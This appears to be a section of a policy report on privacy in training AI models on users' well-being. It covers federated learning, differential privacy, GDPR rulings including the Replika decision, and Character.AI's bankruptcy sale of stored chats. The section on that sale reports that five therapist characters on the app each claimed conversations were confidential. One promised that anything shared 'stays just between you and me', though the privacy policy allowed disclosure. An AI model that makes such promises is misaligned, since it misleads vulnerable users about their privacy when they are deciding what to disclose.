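With Google's newer system, the phone would instead upload an encrypted training example to a sealed server. Daly and colleagues give the example of a decryption key that expires after 30 days, which would be before a conversation's outcome arrived. The phone would therefore have to keep the conversation until then and upload both together. This would be good for privacy, because the server would never need to store a conversation for months.

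Keeping the record on the phone protects people from the company but not from those around them. If a woman's partner reads her phone, a six-month-old copy of a conversation about leaving him may be more dangerous there than on a server. A notification asking how things turned out may also put her at risk. The company could lock the record behind a separate passcode and word the notification vaguely. People also lose the record when they lose or replace their phones, unless they have backed it up.

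### Where the keyboard is a poor model

Someone who types 500 words a day gives Gboard about 90,000 examples of next-word prediction in six months, and the phone can check each guess as soon as the next word appears. A conversation with an assistant yields one outcome over the same six months.

The earlier, optimistic estimate was that training on outcomes could require 10 million follow-ups, or 20 from each of half a million volunteers. If each round used 6,500 answers and each answer counted once, training would take about 1,540 rounds, close to the 1,360 for Gboard's US English model. But that model used no phone more than twice, while each volunteer's phone would have to take part 20 times. There would also be fewer volunteers than phones used for the European Portuguese model, which had the weakest guarantee in the table.

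A small head might converge in fewer training rounds, but it would still need the answers. In Cho and Sun's analysis, doubling the number of examples halves the ordinary error and cuts the extra error from privacy to a quarter. With enough data, random variation in people's lives is therefore a bigger obstacle than the privacy noise.

Phones may also lack the capacity. A two-billion-parameter model is 200 times larger than the largest Gboard model on the new system, and takes up about a gigabyte even when compressed to four bits per parameter. Newer, more expensive phones can run it, so the training data would overrepresent people who can afford them. Training only a small part of the system reduces the computation needed. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier method, FedBiscuit, in which devices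 train only a small model that picks the better of two replies, while the main model stays frozen.

A more basic difference is that large assistants run on servers, which have already received the conversation, so keeping a private copy on the phone doesn't protect it. The server could compute φ and send it to the phone, which would solve the capacity problem, but the method would then hide only the outcome from the company. To protect the conversation as well, the company would have to delete its copy or run the assistant on sealed servers. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a step toward sealed servers, with protected memory that stays on Google's servers and works across a person's devices.

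### Errors and manipulation

Google can test a new keyboard model within weeks by measuring whether people type faster. The developer of a well-being model would have to wait months for comparable evidence, and couldn't read the training examples to find out what had gone wrong. The developer could still examine the finished model's behavior. For example, Meta's researchers could have noticed from their chatbot's replies alone that it tended to say "bye", though the training data helped explain why.

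Manipulation is harder to detect. Suppose each phone's update amounts to a vote on whether challenging or reassuring replies work better. If challenging replies raise well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, genuine phones would split about 52 to 48 in their favor. If 1 percent of the phones were fake and all voted for reassurance, they would cancel about a quarter of that margin. With a more realistic effect of 0.01 standard deviations, genuine phones would split 50.2 to 49.8, and the same number of fakes would reverse the result.

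Clipping keeps a fake phone from influencing the model more than a real one, but secure aggregation hides which phones sent suspicious updates. Fake data is a problem for ordinary training too, but the developer can look for accounts with implausible answers and remove them. The developer of a private system would instead have to verify phones before they joined, which means collecting more information about who the volunteers are.

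### Protecting only the outcome

If the company already has the conversation, what it learns from a follow-up is how the person fared. A developer could protect just that answer. For a yes-or-no question, the phone can use randomized response, which means sending the true answer with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 1, the phone tells the truth 73 percent of the time. Nobody can be sure about any individual, but the developer knows the error rate and can correct for it in the averages.

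When the effects are small, randomized response with ε = 1 requires about 4.7 times as many answers, so it would take 47 million yes-or-no follow-ups instead of 10 million.

Jiang and colleagues developed a more efficient method for protecting preference labels. It randomly rescales each training step instead of flipping the label. Slightly more than half the time, the step goes in the right direction and is larger than usual, and otherwise it goes the wrong way. On average, the steps equal those of ordinary training. The method worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table compares its results on a three-billion-parameter model with those of methods that also protect the text. The scores are the percentage of held-out pairs in which a model picked the preferred reply. The comparison with Cho and Sun's result is rough because they used a different model and fewer examples.

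| Method | What it protects | ε | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Jiang and colleagues) | nothing | no limit | 64.8% |
| Random rescaling (Jiang and colleagues) | the preference | 1 | 63.6% |
| Random rescaling (Jiang and colleagues) | the preference | 0.5 | 59.4% |
| Private gradient training (Jiang and colleagues) | text and preference | 16 | 55% |
| Private head (Cho and Sun) | text and preference | 1 | 59.4% |

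Protecting only the label preserves much more accuracy, but Jiang and colleagues assume that the text isn't sensitive. That assumption is reasonable when annotators compare summaries of public posts, but not when users ask for personal advice. Cho and Sun give the example of a prompt in which a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area describes having early-onset Parkinson's disease. A model trained with label-only protection could still memorize such a message and repeat it.

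Repeated follow-ups weaken the protection too. If a woman's phone answers the same question five times with ε = 1 each time, someone who started with even odds could become 99 percent sure of the true answer. Her phone could avoid this by randomizing the answer once and sending the same result every time. But that works only if her situation hasn't changed, and researchers repeat questions in a long-term study to find out whether it has.

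## The Replika decision and European limits on sensitive data

Privacy techniques can limit what a company learns from well-being answers, but in Europe the company also needs legal permission to collect them. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. The closest case to a well-being mode is probably the Italian data protection authority's action against Replika, a chatbot made by the San Francisco company Luka. Luka presents Replika as a way to improve users' mood and emotional well-being.

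### From an emergency block to a fine

Replika users create a virtual companion that can be a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On February 2, 2023, after press reports about the app, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority suspected several breaches of the GDPR and saw concrete risks to children. Luka blocked access from Italy. In June the authority suspended the order on six conditions, including a new privacy policy, age checks at registration and a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies.

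The investigation led to a final decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), in which the authority judged Luka's conduct as of the day of the block. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each thing it does with personal data. Luka's privacy policy mentioned some legal bases in general terms but didn't connect them to particular uses, and it gave none for training the language model.

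The authority also found the privacy policy incomplete and misleading. It was available only in English, didn't distinguish between using data for chatting and using it for model training, gave no storage period and left users unsure whether their data went to the United States.

Luka said Replika was for adults, but the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. It had no way to block people who said they were children. The authority treated this partly as a breach of data minimization, because Luka was collecting data about children it didn't intend to serve. Age checks were still weak in 2025, because a child could register with a false birth date, correct it afterwards and keep using the app.

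Luka never answered the formal charges. The authority gave the company 30 days to fix the remaining problems. It also fined Luka €5 million, according to its May 2025 press release. The published decision carries a notice that an appeal is pending.

In a similar case, the same authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine in March after OpenAI challenged it. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) reports that the judgment rested almost entirely on one procedural point, so it gives little guidance on whether the training was lawful.

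Luka said it had an office in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge of the case. The Italian authority rejected this claim because Luka supplied no company name, address or documents.

### What Replika's makers trained on

Luka told the authority in 2023 that it used three kinds of user data to improve its model. Users could react to a message with labels such as "love", "funny" or "meaningless", and rate their satisfaction with a conversation as happy, neutral or sad. Luka also took short snippets of conversation to help interpret these responses. It said it removed names and contact details and shuffled the snippets so that nobody could connect them to a person.

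These are approval signals. Even the happy or sad rating was about the conversation, not the user's life. A well-being mode would require more personal questions and would have to keep the link between the data and the user, which Luka said it had removed.

Luka also argued that it collected no special category data, which the GDPR protects most strictly and which includes data on health, sex life, religion and political opinions. It claimed that users had given explicit consent by sharing such details spontaneously. The two claims conflict, since a company needs explicit consent only if it processes special category data. Telling a companion about one's depression is also different from agreeing to let its maker train on the remark.

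The authority hasn't ruled on this argument. It listed Article 9, which covers special category data, among the suspected breaches in 2023 but left it out of the formal charges a year later. It also didn't decide whether Luka's stated bases, a contract for chatting and "legitimate interest" for training, were valid. It opened a separate inquiry into whether Luka had a valid legal basis for training, and asked the company about risk assessments, the types of data used in training and any anonymization. The existing fine was partly for Luka's failure to name a legal basis for training.

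### When a well-being score is health data

To see how the GDPR would apply to a well-being objective, suppose an assistant asks volunteers every Sunday how satisfied they are with their lives and how well they slept. The company stores the answers with that week's chats under a code number. After six months, it trains a reward model on these records.

The records are personal data under the GDPR, which covers any information about an identifiable person. They remain personal data if the company replaces names with codes but keeps the key that links the two.

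Whether the answers are also health data is less obvious. The GDPR's definition includes mental health, so a depression questionnaire clearly qualifies. A rating of 6 out of 10 for life satisfaction may not. But the EU Court of Justice has interpreted special category data broadly in three cases:

- **C-184/20 (2022).** A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organization to file a declaration that named his partner, for publication online. The Court held that a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and that data from which others can deduce a sensitive fact are themselves sensitive.
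- **C-252/21 (2023).** Meta collected data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps, which could include dating services. The Court held that the protection applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that point, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9.
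- **C-21/23 (2024).** A German pharmacy sold nonprescription medicines through Amazon. The Court held that the orders were health data even though customers might have been buying for somebody else. A certain probability was enough.

By this reasoning, several weeks of low scores and bad sleep would probably count as health data, because they suggest depression. But none of the three cases involved a well-being questionnaire, and a company could still argue that a single middling score reveals nothing about health.

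That argument is mostly irrelevant because the chats themselves can include health data. Anthropic's study of personal guidance found that users asked for advice on health or wellness in about 1.6 percent of all conversations. If each conversation independently had that chance of being about health, a user with 100 conversations would have an 80 percent chance of at least one. Under the rule on mixed data, that one conversation could bring the user's entire record under Article 9. The company could try to filter out health conversations before storing anything, but it would then lose many of the conversations a well-being mode is for.

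### Why explicit consent is the likely route

A company that processes special category data needs a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. Few of the possible grounds suit the weekly questions.

| Ground | Article | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 6 | The assistant can give advice without training on what happens to the user later |
| Legitimate interest | 6 | The company must weigh its interest against users' rights, and Article 9 has no equivalent |
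| Data the person has clearly made public | 9 | A private chat isn't public |
| Health care | 9 | A professional bound by secrecy must be responsible for the data |
| Scientific research | 9 | EU or national law must provide for it, and product training may not count |
| Consent | 6 and 9 | It must be free, specific, informed and, for Article 9, explicit |

Legitimate interest is the legal basis AI companies would most like to use, because it doesn't require asking people first. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considered it in Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. A company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that users' interests don't outweigh its own. The Board accepts that building a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest. But the opinion doesn't analyze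 Article 9, and having a legitimate interest doesn't exempt a company from that article.

Even under Article 6, the Court in the Meta case doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' interests, given how much data Meta collected and how little users expected it.

For most companies, that leaves explicit consent. A company would have to ask about training separately from its general terms, and describe what it collects and for how long. In the Meta case, the Court also held that users must be free to refuse data uses that a service doesn't need without giving up the service. The company can offer them an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

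Anderson and colleagues left open whether people could choose their proposed well-being mode without agreeing to follow-ups. Under this ruling, a European company would probably have to offer that choice, because the mode can give franker advice even to someone who never answers a questionnaire.

A user's consent covers only their own data. In the Meta case, the Court applied Article 9 to sensitive information about anyone, including people who don't use the service. If the woman who asked about leaving her partner mentions that he is being treated for alcoholism, her consent doesn't cover his health data. Under a strict reading, the company would have to remove such details before storing the chat, or find another exception. Ordinary chatbots have the same problem, but a company offering a well-being mode would invite people to discuss their relationships and then keep the text for months.

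### Withdrawing from a trained model

Volunteers can withdraw their consent at any time, and the GDPR requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. The company must then stop using the person's record and, unless it has another legal ground for keeping it, delete it. Training before the withdrawal remains lawful, but what should happen to a model already trained on the record is less clear.

If the model contains personal data, storing and running it is a further use of that data, for which the company no longer has consent. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, and the company can keep using it.

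According to Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data from it, or obtain them through its answers, is insignificant. The assessment must consider all the methods that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

A reward model that produces only a score is less likely to fail this test than a chatbot that can repeat its training text. A small scoring layer trained with differential privacy would be even safer, but the Board doesn't specify an acceptable ε. At ε = 7, roughly the level of Google's German keyboard model, one person's data could make some results up to 1,100 times as likely. A regulator might not consider that insignificant, even if no known attack could recover the data.

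Alternatively, the company could retrain the model without the data of volunteers who have withdrawn. If 1 percent of half a million volunteers withdrew each month, 5,000 people would be waiting for a new version by the end of the first month. Retraining every three months would remove each person's influence after six weeks on average.

The company could also divide the volunteers among 50 smaller models, average the models' scores, and retrain only the models affected by a withdrawal. A single withdrawal would then require one-fiftieth as much retraining, but 5,000 withdrawals would almost certainly affect all 50 models.

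The company can train the assistant on the reward model's scores for invented conversations, so the assistant would contain none of the volunteers' text. But if the company had to withdraw the reward model, it might still have to show that none of the personal data had passed into the assistant.

Opinion 28/2024 also covers companies that never had a valid legal basis. Depending on the circumstances, an authority can fine them or order them to delete the training data or the model itself. But if the company has since made the model anonymous, the earlier breach shouldn't affect the lawfulness of running it. A company could therefore still benefit from data it had no right to use.

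### Research and product training

Article 9's research exception can allow the use of sensitive data without consent, but only where EU or national law provides for it. Germany's data protection act, for example, permits such research if it is necessary and the interest in it substantially outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Article 89 requires safeguards, in particular for data minimization. Researchers must use data that don't identify people whenever such data are enough for their purpose.

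The GDPR doesn't define scientific research. Its recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, call for a broad interpretation that includes technological development and privately funded work. A company that compared two versions of an assistant under a published plan, with ethical review and open results, would have a reasonable claim to the research exception.

Continuous training of a commercial product has a much weaker claim. It would produce a better assistant, but perhaps no knowledge that anyone else could check or use. An ethics board might approve a six-month trial, but quarterly updates to a company's reward model have no natural end.

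The GDPR makes it harder for a company to collect data for research and later train on them than to collect data for training and later use them for research. Article 5 requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and bars later uses that are incompatible with those purposes. It doesn't treat later research as incompatible, but it has no such exemption for product training. Anthropic's current terms for interviews cover both research and training. For health data from European participants, Anthropic would need to satisfy Article 9 for each use.

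### How much data and for how long

The weekly questions might fail Article 5's data minimization requirement even if everyone consented. In C-446/21 (2024), the privacy activist Max Schrems challenged Meta's use of his data for advertising. The Court held that a social network can't combine all the personal data it obtains about someone for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, but the Court held that this didn't entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation gathered elsewhere.

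Improving people's lives is a more sympathetic purpose than advertising, but the company would still have to justify each part of the record. It doesn't need the text of any chat to compare two versions of the assistant. Weekly answers also add little to that comparison, since four per person work nearly as well as 28, and a regulator could reasonably ask why the company wanted 52.

Training a reward model on single replies requires the text, so the company would have to show that less intrusive methods weren't good enough. It could point out that Anthropic trained on invented conversations without measuring whether anyone's life improved. It would still struggle to explain why it needed every chat, including those about recipes.

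Training on an outcome measured six months after a conversation justifies keeping that conversation for six months plus the time training takes, but not indefinitely in case a future model could learn more from it. Luka told the Italian authority that it kept data for as long as it considered reasonably necessary to give users a "safe, enjoyable and successful experience", which sets no real limit.

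Article 35 would also require the company to do a data protection impact assessment before collecting anything, because it would be using special category data on a large scale. The company must describe what it plans to do, show that this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and explain how it will reduce them. One risk to the woman asking about her partner is that he sees a follow-up question on her phone. If the remaining risk is high, the company has to consult the regulator before it starts.

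Luka gave the authority an undated, unsigned assessment that named legitimate interest as the basis for training but didn't weigh that interest against users' rights. Because the assessment was undated, the authority couldn't tell whether Luka had identified a legal basis before the block.

### Codes, anonymity and the phone

Data with a code in place of a name are pseudonymous. They are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. The GDPR covers pseudonymous data but not anonymous data, so companies have good reason to describe their data as anonymous.

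Long conversations rarely count as anonymous, because details such as a small town and an unusual job can identify someone without a name. A company could make the data more anonymous after training by deleting the conversations and the key that links them to users, but it needs both to build the training set.

The same data can be personal for one organization and not for another. The Court held in C-413/23 P, in September 2025, that coded data aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone. The GDPR might therefore not apply to a university that received well-being scores without the key or the chats, but it would still apply to the company that held the key.

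Keeping the linked record on the user's phone makes it easier to show data minimization and reduces the risks in an impact assessment, but the GDPR may still apply to the company. The Court has held in other cases that an organization that helps decide why and how data is processed can be responsible for the processing even without access to the data. A company that designs the questions and sends the training program to the phone helps make those decisions.

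The ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law, also applies. It generally requires a company to get consent before reading information stored on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. Training a future model wouldn't normally meet that condition, so Google's federated learning and sealed servers could support a request for consent but are unlikely to remove the need for it.

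### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes were not yet law in early December 2026. The member states had agreed their position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament expected to agree its own position in February. Final negotiations can begin only after that. The text could still change considerably, since members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, which the privacy group noyb analyzed for its *Ranking* (2026).

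The same package included an amendment to a different law, the AI Act, which has been in force since July 2026. Parliament approved the amendment in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). It has a separate rule that allows developers to use special category data to detect and correct bias. A company could use that rule to check whether a well-being mode gave worse advice to some groups, but not to train the mode on people's well-being.

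The GDPR proposals are more relevant to training, but they would help less than their critics and supporters might expect.

| Subject | Commission proposal | Council position | Effect on the weekly design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrower, depending on who holds the data | Unchanged, with new rules on pseudonymous data | Little, because the company holds the key |
| Legitimate interest in AI training | Expressly allowed in a new article | Allowed under Article 6, with a right to object | Helps with Article 6 but not Article 9 |
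| Sensitive data in AI training | Exception for incidental or leftover data | Allowed with new safeguards | Probably little, because the company asks for the data on purpose |
| Scientific research | New definition that allows commercial aims | Definition removed from the first draft compromise | Might help trials, but product training remains doubtful |

White describes the Council's decision on the definition of personal data and its safeguards for sensitive data in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the removal of the research definition. That draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), still included a recital accepting that research can take place in industry.

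*Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a presentation on the negotiations, summarizes a joint opinion from February in which the EU's data protection authorities opposed the narrower definition of personal data. The authorities also saw no need for a special rule on legitimate interest and asked for clearer limits on the exception for leftover sensitive data. But they supported a common definition of scientific research, which could make it easier to tell a well-being trial from product development.

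The exception for leftover data would most help a company that trains on huge collections of text and can't find every mention of an illness. It would be less useful to the developer of a well-being mode, who deliberately asks users every week how they are feeling.

### Facebook's suicide-risk detection

Europeans may already have missed out on one potentially beneficial use of sensitive data. In November 2017 Facebook announced it would expand its use of software that scanned posts and live videos for signs of suicidal thoughts. Reviewers would look at the most worrying cases and sometimes contact emergency services. The company said the system would eventually be available worldwide, except in the EU.

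Facebook's announcement gave no reason for the exception. TechCrunch attributed it to European privacy rules on profiling people with sensitive information, although the GDPR didn't apply until the following May.

Instagram, which has the same owner, gave a clearer explanation in 2020, when it introduced a limited version in Europe. Its software could make harmful posts less visible or remove them, but couldn't refer them to human reviewers unless another user had reported them. Tara Hopkins, then Instagram's head of public policy in Europe, told British journalists that regulators might regard a reviewer's decision to offer help as a mental health assessment, and so as special category data.

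The company held back features because of how it thought regulators might read the law, and its explanation doesn't mention a court or regulator forbidding them, which weakens the precedent. Its caution was still reasonable. The Court later held in the Meta case that a social network can't justify processing everyone's data on the general ground that it might prevent deaths. Article 9's exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is unable to consent.

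It is also unclear how much Europeans lost. Facebook reported more than 100 welfare checks by emergency services in the month before its announcement. That number doesn't show how many people were in danger, how many resented the visit or how many at-risk users the software missed.

False alarms are a serious problem when the danger is rare. Suppose one post in 10,000 comes from somebody at immediate risk, and the software detects 90 percent of those posts but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Only about 8 percent of its alerts would be correct. Human review is therefore essential, but it means strangers read many people's most private posts for no benefit.

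### Whether the rules block useful measurement

Critics of the rules can argue that relying on consent excludes many of the people in crisis whom a well-being study most needs. The law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, considers reliance on consent barely workable for AI training in general, and regrets that the Council moved the proposed rule on legitimate interest into a recital. The European AI Forum, an industry group, complains in *Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026) that European companies face legal uncertainty and inconsistent enforcement that their American and Chinese competitors avoid.

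The rules may also favor training assistants for engagement over users' well-being. A company that counts how often people return can argue that its logs contain no health data. If it also asks whether those people's health is getting worse, Article 9 applies, and the company faces stricter rules because it tried to detect harm.

This objection is good, but the difference is partly a matter of enforcement. A company that trains on chat text to increase engagement is probably also using health data, and under the Court's rulings it doesn't matter whether it was looking for that data. Regulators could reduce the advantage of engagement training by applying Article 9 to it as strictly as to well-being surveys.

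The law hasn't prevented researchers from asking about well-being. The UK kept the GDPR's rules on special category data after leaving the EU, and the UK AI Security Institute still ran two large trials with questions about mental health. European law has also made some research possible. Dash and colleagues' study of ChatGPT memories relied on people's legal right to obtain their own data.

Berjon argues more broadly in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that people and businesses invest and transact more readily when they can rely on the rules. If the same is true of personal disclosures, strong data protection could lead users to answer a developer's questions more honestly. Nobody has tested this for well-being questions, although Saha's finding that people censor themselves under observation is consistent with it.

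In practice, the rules restrict training much more than evaluation. Evaluating an assistant in a two-group trial would require about 3,900 volunteers if 80 percent stayed to the end. If one user in a thousand agreed, the company would have to ask 3.9 million people, which is feasible for a popular assistant.

Collecting 10 million follow-ups to train a reward model would be far harder. If the assistant had 110 million users in the EU and one in a thousand volunteered, each of the 110,000 volunteers would have to answer about 91 times, or every week for 21 months. The company could instead collect the data in countries with weaker rules, then offer Europeans an assistant trained on how the lives of people in those countries had gone.

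## Character.AI's bankruptcy and the fate of stored conversations

People who tell an assistant something intimate have to trust its maker and anyone who later buys the records or obtains them through a court. Character.AI, the companion app whose users had donated chats to Zhang's team, went bankrupt in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including stored conversations. By then, ChatGPT's logs had become evidence in a copyright lawsuit. A record linking conversations to users' long-term well-being would be exposed in the same ways, although neither company collected its records to train on well-being.

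### From the filing to the auction

Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, which lets a business keep running while it reorganizes or sells its assets. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). At least seven families had sued it over suicides or mental health harms that they blamed on its chatbots. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", which generally means that a buyer doesn't take on the seller's debts.

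On October 27 the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect people's privacy. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the app then had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. The company replied that the law didn't require an ombudsman because its privacy policy already permitted the sale, but that it was willing to accept one in some circumstances. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the judge, Brendan Shannon, at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. He later ordered the appointment, and by November 18 the Trustee had chosen Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, according to *Keeping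 Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a press release from Oregon's justice department.

By then Character.AI had picked an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm that had existed for one day. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Shannon approved the bid only on condition that Character.AI name the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

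In late November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) summarizes their case. The chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company had linked each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if it had flagged the user. Under the proposed terms, the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honor requests to delete data, and could resell the data.

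Smirks and Pangs won the auction anyway, with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the technology, without the chats. Even if the whole winning bid had been for the chats of the roughly 19 million adult US accounts, it would come to about $1.70 per account. Zhang's team had paid $20 to each person who donated messages they had written.

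Shannon was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around December 31. As of December 5, the chats had not been transferred.

### The company's reply

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". It said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running, and that user information would move with the platform so people could still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said the sale excluded the accounts of users under 18 and all associated data. Bradbury (2026) points out in *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale* that the attorneys general had objected to an earlier version of the deal.

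The reply is partly persuasive. Many users would be upset to lose their characters, and a new owner who runs the same app is much closer to what they expected than a data broker. But an owner who runs the app could still use the chats for something else. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the opening contract didn't restrict how the buyer could use or transfer the information afterwards. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's template contract contained none of the nine conditions on user data that an earlier coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested. Character.AI now describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards. Users could rely on that more if Shannon wrote the standards into his order.

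Excluding minors' accounts is also difficult because the company has to know who is a minor, and children can enter a false birth date, as they could on Replika. Some users have also turned 18 since writing their chats. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, so a user who was 17 then may now have an adult account containing conversations from childhood. The attorneys general wanted the court to protect any chat that someone wrote as a minor, but the company's announcement covers only the accounts of users under 18.

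The sale also includes the AI models, which Character.AI has said it trains on users' interactions. In the opinion piece *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that deleting children's chats wouldn't remove what the models had learned from them. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, addressed this problem by requiring WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy certain children's data and any models built on it. A settlement with the photo app Everalbum had a similar requirement. Jones doesn't show that anyone can recover a chat from Character.AI's models, so the argument for destroying the models depends mostly on whether the company was allowed to use the data.

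### What the characters promised

Rijo (2026) reports in *What the therapist bot heard* that consumer groups tested the app's five most popular therapist and psychiatrist characters, and all five claimed that the conversation was confidential. One character promised a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

Character.AI's privacy policy of July 1, 2026 allowed the company to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets. The Trustee called this ambiguous because the policy mentions disclosing personal information but not selling or transferring it, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). The policy also told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

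In the company's defense, a language model generated the characters' promises, and the app warns users that the characters aren't real people. But someone who asks a chatbot whether it will keep a secret is deciding whether to tell it, and very few people would stop at that moment to read the privacy policy's clause on business transfers. The developer of a well-being mode could avoid this problem fairly easily by testing how the assistant answers questions about privacy and correcting any answer that promises more than the policy does.

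### What American law protects

The US has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Since 2005 the Bankruptcy Code has had a rule for customer data, which Congress added after Toysmart, an online toy store, tried to sell customer information that it had promised never to share. The rule applies if a company told people that it wouldn't transfer their personal information to outsiders and that policy was in effect on the day it filed for bankruptcy. The company can then sell the information in either of two situations:

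- The sale is consistent with the policy.
- A court approves the sale after the appointment of an ombudsman and a hearing. The judge has to consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown that the sale would break another law.

People therefore get a hearing when a company has made this promise, but a judge can still approve the sale. A company that never made the promise faces less scrutiny. The timing also matters, because Character.AI updated its policy about three months before it filed for bankruptcy, while it was already looking for a buyer. The Trustee wanted the company to document earlier versions of the policy and how it had told users about the changes.

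The definition of personal information also fits chats poorly, though it suits a toy store's customer list. It covers names, home and email addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers, card numbers and other details that would let someone identify or contact the person. A long conversation about a marriage may identify the person who wrote it, but the law gives it no extra protection for being intimate.

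HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, normally doesn't cover such a conversation, though many people assume it does. The law applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle data for them. If a woman tells her psychiatrist that she is depressed, HIPAA covers the psychiatrist's notes, but it normally doesn't cover the same sentence typed into a companion app, even if the character calls itself a psychiatrist. HIPAA would probably cover a well-being mode that a hospital offered to its patients, but it would not cover the same mode in a consumer app.

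The FTC can act against companies that HIPAA doesn't cover, because it enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In 2023 it accused the online therapy company BetterHelp of promising to keep health information private and then giving email addresses and intake questionnaire answers, such as whether someone had been in therapy before, to Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising and to ask the recipients to delete what they had. The case is a good precedent for treating answers about well-being as sensitive, but the FTC brought it years after BetterHelp had shared the data.

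Some states have gone further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in 2024, covers mental health information and anything a company infers about a person's health from other data. A company needs a signed authorization to sell such information, and users can sue. But the act doesn't count a transfer in a bankruptcy as a sale if the buyer takes over the business's assets and the transfer otherwise complies with the act. Character.AI's buyer would fit that exception better than a data broker would, but it would still have to delete a Washington user's health data on request.

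Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots is stricter but covers fewer products. With a few exceptions, it bars the supplier from selling or sharing what Utah users type. It applies to chatbots that the company presents, or a reasonable person would see, as a source of therapy or help with a mental health condition. Character.AI could argue that it offers entertainment, but its therapist characters are the strongest evidence against that. A well-being mode would also raise the question of whether the law applies, and a developer might be tempted to call it coaching to avoid being covered.

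A bankruptcy judge who applies the test above has to consider whether a sale would break these state laws. The attorneys general argue that state law bars Character.AI from selling sensitive chats, and that federal law bars it from sharing information about children under 13 without a parent's permission.

### Risk scores as sensitive data

The attorneys general didn't explain in their announcement what Character.AI's risk scores measure. Companies usually create such scores for good reasons, such as noticing that someone has mentioned suicide several times. The mode Anderson and colleagues propose would need something similar to watch for rising distress and dependence.

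Once someone else owns the data, they can use the same risk score to find vulnerable people. Sorting a table by that score is far easier than reading millions of chats to find out who is desperate.

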